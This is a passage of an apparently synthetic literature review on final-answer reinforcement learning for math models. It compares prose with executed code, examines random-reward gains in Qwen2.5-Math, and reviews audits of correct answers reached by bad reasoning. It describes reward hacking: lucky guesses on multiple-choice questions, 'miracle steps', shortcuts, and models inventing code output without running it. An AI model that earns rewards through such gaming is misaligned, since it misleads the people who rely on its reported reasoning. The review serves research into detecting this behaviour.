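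A month after the ReFT paper, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* how sensitive prose training can be to this setting. With their method, which starts some attempts partway through a worked solution, Llama 2 scored 50.5% on GSM8K when β was 0.05, 46.6% with no penalty and 44.1% when β was 0.1. These results make 0.05 look like a reasonable choice for prose, though Xi and colleagues didn't try 0.01. The higher penalty also can't explain Galactica's 0.06-point gain on MathQA by itself, because Galactica still gained more than five points on both GSM8K and SVAMP when trained on prose with the same penalty.

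The warm-up on multiple-choice MathQA lasted five epochs for prose and two for programs. Luong and colleagues lengthened the prose warm-up to reduce reward hacking. This makes sense, since a model that starts out with more valid solutions will have fewer lucky ones among its rewarded traces. The prose runs therefore already had some protection and might have done even worse with two epochs, so the longer warm-up may hide part of the effect that the footnote describes. On GSM8K programs, the only setting for which they compare warm-up lengths, no length had a clear advantage.

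The training sets differed slightly in size between formats. A bigger problem is that removing the options from the prose format came with three other changes, any of which could have affected Galactica's gain. The version without options had 8,955 prose traces instead of 14,862, its warm-up lasted ten epochs, and its numeric answers made the partial reward of 0.1 possible.

The most important result missing from the paper is one for programs on MathQA without options. If Galactica's programs had gained about six points there as well, that would suggest that the options weren't hurting them, as the footnote implies. A gain of eleven points would suggest that the options had been hurting programs about as much as prose. Luong and colleagues had 7,672 program traces for this version of the dataset but report only prose scores on it.

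### A rough estimate of guessing

The SFT scores allow a rough estimate of how often bad reasoning reached the right letter. Luong and colleagues make no such estimate. It comes from putting their scores into the formula for the lucky-answer rate, g. Suppose that Galactica's prose score without options, 40.08%, is the share of problems that it can solve by valid reasoning. With options it scored 58.07%. If the difference is all luck, then

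$$g = \frac{0.5807 - 0.4008}{1 - 0.4008} \approx 0.30$$

and about 31% of the correct answers (17.99 of 58.07 points) came from having the options. The same calculation for CodeLLAMA gives a g of 0.30 and a share of 33%. A blind guess among five options succeeds 20% of the time, so these values would mean that the models guessed somewhat better than blindly, for instance by choosing the option closest to a wrong result.

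The size is at least plausible. It implies undeserved rewards in 18% of responses to five-option questions, which is between the rates Guo and colleagues measured for two-option and ten-option questions on another benchmark.

One weakness of the estimate is that it compares separately trained models. Jie and colleagues also prompted a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to write both formats, which avoids this problem. Its Python programs did slightly better than its prose on GSM8K (78.0% against 75.3%) but far worse on multiple-choice MathQA (45.5% against 60.6%). The guessing that Jie and colleagues saw in prose would explain the MathQA gap, though some of it may instead come from sound programs whose result didn't match a rounded option.

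Still, 0.30 is probably too high. The model without options had 40% fewer training traces, which could have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to guessing. Options can also help a model legitimately by showing how far to round and which unit to use, and a model that gets 172 and finds no such option could fix its multiplication. A numeric check might also reject correct answers that a letter would have made unambiguous.

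The program scores also suggest that a good part of the difference between the two versions of MathQA isn't due to lucky guesses. After SFT, CodeLLAMA's programs scored 64.79% with options in the ReFT experiments and 47.04% without options in Jin and colleagues' *Parrot* experiments. This drop of 17.75 points is nearly as large as the 18.69-point drop for CodeLLAMA's prose, even though a program that must match an option exactly has little opportunity to guess. The two program scores aren't strictly comparable, since Jin and colleagues trained on 5,706 problems for ten epochs and Luong and colleagues on 15,250 for 40.

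The estimate is also for test problems. During reinforcement learning, the policy trained on problems whose solutions it had just imitated for five epochs, so it probably solved more of them properly. If so, the undeserved share of its rewards was below 31% on average.

### The human rating of GSM8K programs

Luong and colleagues had people read some correct solutions, but only programs and only on GSM8K. They took 50 test questions that the SFT, warm-up and ReFT models had all answered correctly. Four annotators rated each program's logic, variable names and compactness from 0 to 1, without knowing which model had written it.

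| Model | Logic | Naming | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| SFT | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| ReFT | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.996 |

The logic scores are the closest thing in the paper to a measure of undeserved rewards. The warm-up model lost about 2.5 points in total over its 50 programs, which is consistent with two or three programs reaching the right answer through bad logic. After reinforcement learning, the loss was 0.4 points. So training on final answers didn't make the logic of these programs worse and may have improved it.

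However, the rating did not include natural-language solutions, so it can't show that programs are the safer format. It also covered only questions that even the warm-up model answered correctly. These are easy questions, and lucky answers make up a larger share of the rewards on hard ones. With only 50 programs in the sample, the true rate of bad logic on such questions could still have been as high as about 6% even if every program had been perfect. Each annotator rated a different portion, so there is no way to check how well they agreed.

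A larger count is still possible, because Luong and colleagues have released the warm-up, SFT and ReFT versions of Galactica for GSM8K. Anyone could use them to sample solutions to harder problems and read the ones with correct answers. That would settle little about MathQA, whose questions, unlike GSM8K's, are multiple-choice.

### Later runs of the same recipe

Two later studies repeated parts of the experiment because each needed ordinary PPO as a baseline for a new method. Neither is fully independent, since both share two authors with the ReFT paper and use its KL coefficients of 0.05 for prose and 0.01 for programs. The table gives the gains of plain reinforcement learning over SFT.

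| Study | Model | Dataset | Prose gain | Program gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Llama 2 | GSM8K | 3.12 | 5.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2 | GSM8K | 0.91 | 5.38 |
| | CodeLLAMA | GSM8K | 8.34 | 7.73 |
| | Llama 2 | SVAMP | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| | CodeLLAMA | SVAMP | 5.60 | 2.90 |
| | Llama 2 | MathQA, no options | 4.30 | −1.12 |
| | CodeLLAMA | MathQA, no options | 2.99 | 1.12 |

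Including the two ReFT comparisons, programs gained more than prose on GSM8K in four cases out of five. This supports the view that programs often benefit more from reinforcement learning, even without answer options to guess from. Xi and colleagues also trained Galactica and CodeLLAMA to write GSM8K programs, with gains of 9.0 and 7.4 points, but they have no prose results for those models.

The last two rows give the program result that Luong and colleagues left out. Taken at face value, they fit the footnote well, because programs lead on MathQA with answer options but fall behind without them. If programs had led simply because they were better suited to reinforcement learning on this dataset, they should have stayed ahead.

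But these two rows are weak evidence either way. To save computation, Jin and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA) in the program runs, and they don't mention doing so for prose. On MathQA they also used a learning rate of 1e-8, thirty times lower than on the other datasets. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, so the program models may hardly have changed. The prose models started from a very low base, which left more easy gains to make. CodeLLAMA's prose scored 22.37% after SFT, compared with 37.32% in the ReFT experiments.

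Neither study trained on the multiple-choice version, and no one seems to have repeated the original comparison of prose and programs with answer options. Developers who worried about guessing mostly changed the question set instead. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two reasoning models from 2025, either dropped multiple-choice questions from reinforcement learning or rewrote them as open-ended ones. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025), which extends reinforcement learning beyond mathematics, reports a 1.21% improvement from making every question open-ended instead of mixing formats.

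As with ReFT, the benefit of removing options seems to depend on the model. In one of their medical experiments, Guo and colleagues discarded the questions that make no sense without options and removed the options from the rest. Training on these questions instead of the originals raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score by about 1.5 points and left Qwen2-7B's unchanged.

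## Whether the code or its execution does the work

In the ReFT experiments, an interpreter ran every program the model wrote, so we can't separate the effect of writing code from the effect of executing it. According to the footnote, the code helps because programs are more rigorous than natural language. The argument about where the final answer comes from implies instead that execution helps. Comparing prose with code that is never run can separate these explanations, since the code should do better only if writing in code is what helps.

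### Prose, simulated code and executed code

Tong and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) made this comparison by giving a model each problem with two prompts. One asked for reasoning in prose and forbade code. The other asked the model to write a Python program, work through in text what the program would do, and then answer. They also ran the program in Python to get a third answer. The model produces the answer with both prose and simulated code, and simulated and executed code use the same program, so each comparison changes only one thing.

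The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, graph algorithms, dynamic programming and hard optimization problems such as the travelling salesman problem. With 1,113 problem instances, six models and three random seeds, each method produced 20,034 answers. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Codestral, a coding model.

| Method | Accuracy | Gain over the row above, in points (95% interval) |
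|---|---|---|
| Prose | 17.21% | |
| Code that the model simulates | 17.37% | 0.15 (−0.30 to 0.61) |
| The same code, run in Python | 48.84% | 31.47 (29.20 to 33.71) |

Writing the reasoning in code made almost no difference unless Python ran the code. Execution improved each of the six models' results by more than 23 points, while switching from prose to simulated code changed them by between −1.2 points (GPT-4o-mini) and +0.8 points (Codestral).

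The scores are low partly because all three methods scored zero on ten tasks, including some sorting tasks. These models can write a sorting program, so a mismatch in answer format probably caused some of those failures. The ten tasks make up only about a tenth of the instances and can't explain a difference between methods.

Tong and colleagues also had models translate programs back into prose, to test whether the code had lost useful information. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 39.0% of a sample correctly when given only the question, 56.5% when also given its own prose reasoning, and 52.0% when given the translated program instead of that reasoning. The programs therefore contained most of the useful information, though perhaps not all.

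This experiment measured how accurately prompted models answer, not the quality of rewards in training. Two formats with equal accuracy could still contain different shares of lucky answers. But the paired results do show what a final-answer reward would have done with these traces:

| | Running the code gives the right answer | Running the code gives a wrong answer or none |
|---|---|---|
| Model's simulated answer is right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
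| Model's simulated answer is wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

Without an interpreter, 17.37% of the traces would earn the reward. In about 9% of those (1.61% of all traces), the program doesn't return the rewarded answer, and running the code would prevent the reward. Some of these programs may have been sound but crashed, so at most about 9% of the rewards would go to answers that the program failed to return because it was faulty.

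Execution would add rewards far more often than it would remove them. In 33.08% of all traces, the program returns the right answer but the model predicts its output incorrectly, so the trace would earn no reward without an interpreter. This is about 20 times as common as the reverse, where the model gives the right answer but the program does not. On these tasks, an interpreter would improve the rewards mainly by crediting programs that work, and only slightly by denying rewards for lucky answers. Multiple-choice questions should show a different pattern because their answers are much easier to guess.

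The accuracy gain from execution also seems to be shrinking as models improve. On a subset of 350 instances, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code, so execution added about 13 points instead of 31. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% with prose and 73.4% with simulated code, but the simulated-code score covers only 158 responses, against 330 for prose, apparently because the scoring script couldn't read the rest. Counting the missing responses as wrong would lower the scores to 50% for prose and 33% for simulated code, so this result is weak evidence on whether Opus is an exception to the finding about code.

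A model that simulates code perfectly would gain no accuracy from an interpreter. But it could still answer without following its program, and a reward based only on the final answer wouldn't detect this.

### Program styles under supervised fine-tuning

In 2023, Jie and colleagues compared programs with prose reasoning, using supervised fine-tuning on two sizes of Galactica. They ran all their programs, so this comparison, like the ReFT results, does not separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. But they also compared several kinds of program with each other, which holds execution constant and varies only how the program is written.

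The experiments used Python and Wolfram Language, which is the language of Mathematica, with three styles of program in each. A self-describing program takes its variable names from the question, such as `hourly_rate`. A comment-describing program uses abstract names such as `v1` and explains them in comments. A non-describing program uses abstract names without comments. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, MathQA and SVAMP.

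| Format | 6.7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 51.2% | 64.7% |
| Python, self-describing | 63.7% | 72.0% |
| Python, comment-describing | 61.2% | 71.4% |
| Python, non-describing | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| Wolfram, self-describing | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Wolfram, comment-describing | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Wolfram, non-describing | 58.3% | 66.7% |

The best Python style beat prose by 12.5 points on the smaller model and 7.3 on the larger one. The gaps were 16.1 and 10.9 points on GSM8K, and 6.1 and 0.6 on multiple-choice MathQA. The gap should narrow with model size if the interpreter mostly makes up for arithmetic errors, because larger models make fewer such errors. Python usually did better than Wolfram, though the smaller model scored about the same in both languages when it wrote comments.

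Non-describing programs, which contain the least natural language, had the lowest average accuracy of the program styles in both programming languages and at both model sizes. This complicates Jie and colleagues' conclusion that more rigid formats work better. In Python, the smaller model solved 69.3% of SVAMP with self-describing names, compared with 59.1% for non-describing programs. The way a program is written therefore affects accuracy, and some natural language inside it evidently helps a model keep track of the problem.

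Prose had one advantage, which was that more questions received at least one correct solution. When Jie and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K question from the larger model, at least one prose solution was right on 94.3% of the questions, compared with 91.0% for self-describing Python, even though individual prose solutions were right less often (58.0% versus 67.6%). They attribute such differences to the greater diversity of prose traces. Luck could also contribute, because a hundred varied attempts at a hard question give bad reasoning many chances to produce the correct answer when it is a small whole number.

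### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

Some models simulate running code without being prompted to. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, wrote Python in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no interpreter. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote code that applies the distance formula, then an output line reading 10.816653826391969, and then the answer 3√13. The model generated the output line as ordinary text, without running the code, but the number is correct.

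Before reinforcement learning, 60.9% of Qwen2.5-Math's responses with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. The model might have used code mainly on problems suited to code, so Shao and colleagues also forced it to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.6% to 22.2% in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Code can therefore help without execution, but only in models that have learned to use it that way. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included many worked solutions with code and its output. Tong and colleagues' near-zero average doesn't rule out such cases.

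The experiment that drew the most attention gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever its answer. After 300 steps of GRPO, this had raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. Rewarding answers that matched labels known to be wrong raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding any response that put something in the answer box raised it by 13.8. Under random rewards, the share of responses with Python rose to as much as 95.6%. The scores of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell with such rewards.

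A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Part of the gain may come from a low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without training, and that papers in this area often compare against weaker baselines. The result from forcing the opening sentence supports their objection, since that alone produced 15 of the 21.4 points without training. Even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial score. But a low starting point doesn't explain why random rewards would move the model towards its better behavior, and researchers have offered three explanations for that.

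**Clipping amplifies habits.** When the rewards are random, GRPO's positive and negative advantages cancel out on average. Clipping can upset the balance because it limits the increase in a token's probability to a fixed proportion of its old value:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \le \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

With the usual clipping threshold ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one update, while a token with probability 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Common behavior therefore has more room to grow than rare behavior, and in Qwen2.5-Math the common behavior is writing Python. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, the reliable gain disappeared, though individual runs sometimes improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but by the February 2026 revision they gave clipping as the explanation.

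*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from spurious rewards to the model having memorized test problems in its pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi summarize its main evidence. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ends, rewards not based on true answers changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers through which training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

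**Strong models tolerate random rewards.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both of those explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also got gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although without clipping its training broke down soon afterwards.

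The calculation about clipping is less decisive than it looks, because under random rewards a small bias in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps, while the large part of the update changes direction each time and mostly cancels out.

Chen and colleagues' own account has a gap too. Suppose that n of the G responses in a group are correct. True rewards would give those n responses a total push, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

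$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right)$$

When n of G responses are correct, random rewards reduce the total push towards correct answers by n(G − n)/G on average. For 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model has less to lose. But the total push is also n(G − n)/G, so random rewards leave no average push towards correct answers, however strong the model. The smaller loss helps explain why training strong models with random rewards is more stable, but not why those models improve.

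The best evidence against memorization as the only cause comes from *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and checked whether they could complete truncated test questions. On a set of puzzles about newly defined operations, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could complete any question word for word. Random rewards still raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%, while correct rewards raised them to 82.4% and 76.0%. On ciphers and other puzzles that the models rarely solved even with many attempts, random rewards had little effect or worsened performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on whether the model already has the relevant ability.

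The debate was still open in late 2026. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies are hard to reconcile because they use different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could amplify memorized answers in one model and a habit of writing code in another. All three trace the gain to something the model could already do. A rise in code use during training is therefore not evidence that the rewards have become more accurate, and here it occurred when the rewards were unrelated to the answers.

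### What correct rewards do to the format

All the rewards sharply increased Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python at first, but with rewards based on true answers, that use then declined as the model's natural-language reasoning improved. Shao and colleagues found code in 237 of its 500 MATH-500 responses at step 150, down from 325 before training. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 78.2% over the same period.

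| Format before → after | Problems | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | 63.6% → 72.1% |
| Code → prose | 160 | 58.1% → 78.1% |
| Prose → code | 72 | 27.8% → 77.8% |
| Prose → prose | 103 | 28.2% → 88.3% |

The model switched to prose on nearly half of the problems it had first answered in code, and its accuracy on them rose by 20 percentage points. After training, it was right on about 82% of the problems it answered in prose and 74% of those it answered in code, whereas before training it had been more accurate in code. These figures don't show that prose caused the improvement, since the model may have kept using code for harder problems. But the model didn't need code to benefit from correct rewards. It also improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers only if the response contained no Python.

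Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without. Training it on true answers, majority answers or even incorrect labels made it write code less often. Across the rewards that changed how often it wrote code, accuracy rose by an average of 30.6 points, and 93.9% of that gain came from problems where the model switched from code to prose. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its responses and was also more accurate in prose, but it moved away from code only when the rewards came from true or majority answers.

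All these counts come from MATH-500, where accuracy rose as responses shifted from code to prose. Code may matter more on harder problems. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect labels and gave no reward to responses containing Python, accuracy on MATH-500 rose as much as it had without that restriction, but it rose less on AMC and AIME, two sets of harder competition problems.

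Training can also make a model overuse one method. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models with correct rewards and averaged their results over MATH-500, Minerva and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but after about 300 steps the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below its starting level. They found that training spreads the strategy that works on easily solved problems to other problems, where it may work less well. If prose works better than code on most of the training problems, it could therefore displace code even on problems that suit code better.

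A final-answer reward favors whichever format is rewarded more often, and for these Qwen models that was increasingly prose. The lack of an interpreter put code at a disadvantage, since execution would have raised its accuracy and perhaps kept it in use. None of these studies trained a model with both an interpreter and a free choice of format. But execution adds less accuracy for stronger models, so a developer who wants program traces to keep rewards accurate shouldn't rely on the model to keep producing them.

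Training a model to answer in code is easy. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that contained the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 training steps. But the model can still make up the code's output under this reward. The ReFT program runs prevented that by taking the answer only from the interpreter.

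## Audits of natural-language solutions that reached the right answer

The number of undeserved rewards an interpreter could prevent depends on how often bad reasoning earns a reward when a model writes in prose. Several groups have estimated this by collecting solutions with right answers and having people or other models check the steps. They found bad reasoning in anywhere from under 5% to over 50% of these solutions. Differences in problem difficulty and in the definition of a bad step each explain much of the spread.

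### Grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* reports an early count of mistakes in GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer. DeepMind researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways and took 200 correctly answered problems from each version. Human annotators looked for the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is false or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution.

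| Training | Wrong final answers | Bad reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer training, no SFT | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| SFT, then final-answer training | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| SFT, solutions chosen by a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT, solutions chosen by a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

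The low end of each range counts only the mistakes that both annotators marked, and the high end counts those that either one marked. The ranges are wide, so the annotators often disagreed about what was a mistake, even in a few lines of grade-school arithmetic.

Final-answer training here was simpler than PPO. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and the researchers fine-tuned it on ones with the right answer. The model in the first row was given only five worked solutions, all in its prompt. It answered about as accurately as the SFT model, but its reasoning was wrong nearly twice as often.

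Step-level feedback cut the rate of bad reasoning from 11.4% to 3.5%. Annotators marked the steps of 1,560 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those marks and used it to pick the best of 96 attempts. A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human marks 85% of the time, while the labels it was trained on agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside this kind of mathematics.

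In one example of a bad trace, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly gets six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get the correct answer, 12. A program would contain `2 * 3 * 2`, which includes no such false statement. So programs can have fewer bad steps partly because they contain fewer statements that could be false.

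### Miracle steps in competition problems

On harder problems, a much larger share of right answers comes from bad reasoning. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and a final-answer reward. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then read its solutions to problems from MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. They judged 403 solutions with right answers and found 152 (38%) of them invalid.

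Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws into six types. They did not test programs, so the last column is inferred for each type from the earlier argument about execution.

| Type of flaw | Cases | Effect of running a program |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 | Leaves it open |
| Numerical coincidence, such as getting 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for numerator plus denominator | 22 | Leaves it open |
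| General rule inferred from a few cases | 21 | Leaves it open |
| Miracle step | 21 | Closes it, unless the program hard-codes the value |
| Unproved assumption, such as taking a triangle to be equilateral | 18 | Leaves it open |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer, such as x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 | Removes arithmetic slips only |

A miracle step is a jump to a correct result that the preceding steps don't support. In one example, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes x = 73, which is correct. A program that solved the same equation would have returned −827.

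Of the 131 cases, 21 (16%) are miracle steps. Even if every harmless error were an arithmetic slip, running a program would directly address only 27% of the cases. The other flaws are mostly gaps in a proof whose conclusion happens to be true, and a program can have the same gaps. Some are also minor. For example, a strict grader would take off a mark for not ruling out x = 0, but few people would say the solution reached its answer by luck.

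To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws. They think the model memorized many of the answers in pretraining, though they acknowledge the evidence is only correlational.

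They also measured how much lucky answers inflate Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N solutions has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires the reasoning to be sound, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2024 with N = 1,024, the model's verified score was 26.7%, which was 31.2 points below its standard score. Extra attempts kept raising the standard score, while the verified score levelled off at around 64 attempts.

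Mang and colleagues then replaced the final-answer reward with a rubric-based one. Gemini wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to grade solutions with these schemes. After training on those grades, the verified score rose to 62.6% and the gap narrowed to 21.3 points. In a larger set of solutions checked by Gemini, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

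The human labels show a smaller improvement. After rubric training, the annotators judged 153 of the 457 solutions with right answers invalid, or 33%, and the drop from 38% is within sampling error. One reason for the difference is that the count of miracle steps excludes every solution that Gemini gave full marks, so it misses flaws that the rubric can't detect. The rubric-trained model also solved more problems, presumably including harder ones. It found valid solutions to many more problems, but when it reached a right answer, its reasoning was not clearly more likely to be valid.

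Gemini was a fairly strict judge. It rejected 17% of the solutions the annotators accepted, and it accepted 3% of those they rejected. Even that 3% could matter at N = 1,024, because one mistaken acceptance is enough to count a problem as solved.

Stronger models make the same kinds of mistakes. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. Annotators found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen because they tend to elicit bad reasoning, so these rates are little guide to performance on ordinary problems. o4-mini's solutions were also so terse that some apparent gaps may just be omitted steps.

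### Shortcuts on frontier science benchmarks

In a larger audit, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They applied a different standard, looking for solutions that replace the step a problem is meant to test with a shortcut, such as searching numerically or guessing an answer and checking that it fits. A panel of three models judged each solution without seeing the reference answer, and no model judged its own work.

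GPT-4.1, which Ren and colleagues included as a weaker reference, got 44.1% of its right answers by a shortcut, the highest share of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, 8.2%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both at about 21%. Guessing a formula was the most common shortcut in mathematics (44% of cases), followed by guessing the answer (25%).

To check the panel, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing its verdicts. The panel agreed with them 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. With this much disagreement, though, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that the models really differ.

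Some of these shortcuts are valid reasoning. In the main mathematical example, the problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root to estimate the primes' size, tests nearby numbers, and finds six primes that multiply to the given number. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended derivation with a search. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right, and the solution would deserve a reward.

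Their standard would be especially awkward for programs, which often solve problems by searching. It also differs a lot from checking for wrong steps. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with right answers, it found errors in 53% of the solutions without shortcuts and no errors in 15% of those with shortcuts.

Many of the shortcuts seem to have hidden an inability to solve the problem rigorously, though. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and to say so when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. In mathematics, the strictest version of this instruction lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 44.0%, but the share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts hardly changed, falling from 41.8% to 40.6%. When the models avoided a shortcut, they mostly gave up on the problem instead of finding a proper derivation.

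### Whether final-answer training improves the reasoning

These audits examine a model at a single point in time, and researchers disagree about whether training on final answers gradually improves reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both got many attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without teaching it new ones.

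Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's successes after many attempts are lucky. They count a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and valid reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judges the reasoning, reading each trace several times. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B outperformed the original on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it had none on Minerva.

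Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. So luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems. But six AIME problems is a very small sample, and finding one valid solution to a problem doesn't show how many of the other right answers to it were lucky.

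The share of right answers with valid reasoning matters more for the accuracy of rewards. Wen and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-32B and found that this share rose steadily from the first steps. Many traces were still flawed late in training, even on problems that the model nearly always answered correctly. In *FAPO*, by contrast, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the same collection and found no such improvement. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose.

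If the share of right answers reached through invalid reasoning stays constant while accuracy rises, the lucky-answer rate g, the fraction of invalid traces that reach the right answer, must have gone up. Suppose, for illustration, that valid reasoning always gives the right answer, that accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, and that the share stays at 30%. At first, 14 of 100 traces are valid and 6 of the other 86 reach the right answer, so g is 7%. Later, 42 are valid and 18 of the other 58 reach the right answer, so g is 31%. One would expect this increase if training reinforced habits that produce right answers without valid reasoning.

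The reported flaws could also come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly flags a fixed share of sound solutions, it will keep reporting flaws however good the reasoning gets. Ding and colleagues themselves found that many models are too strict as judges and flag things like unsimplified fractions.

Other evidence is inconclusive. In the DeepMind experiments, the rate of bad reasoning was about the same before final-answer training (11.4%, after SFT) as after it (12.1%). Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained a tiny Qwen model on GSM8K and found fewer errors in its traces afterwards. However, their judge, GPT-4o, classified only 57.8% of a human-labelled test set correctly, and they stress that a trace without local errors can still be invalid as a whole. The ReFT raters found the logic of correct GSM8K programs no worse after reinforcement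 learning, but they didn't examine natural-language solutions.

Training made valid solutions more common in both sides' results. In Ding and colleagues' run, the number of right answers grew while about 70% of the solutions that reached them were valid. It is still unclear whether training also makes a right answer better evidence of valid reasoning, as results so far vary with the model and the judge.

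### Difficulty and answer format

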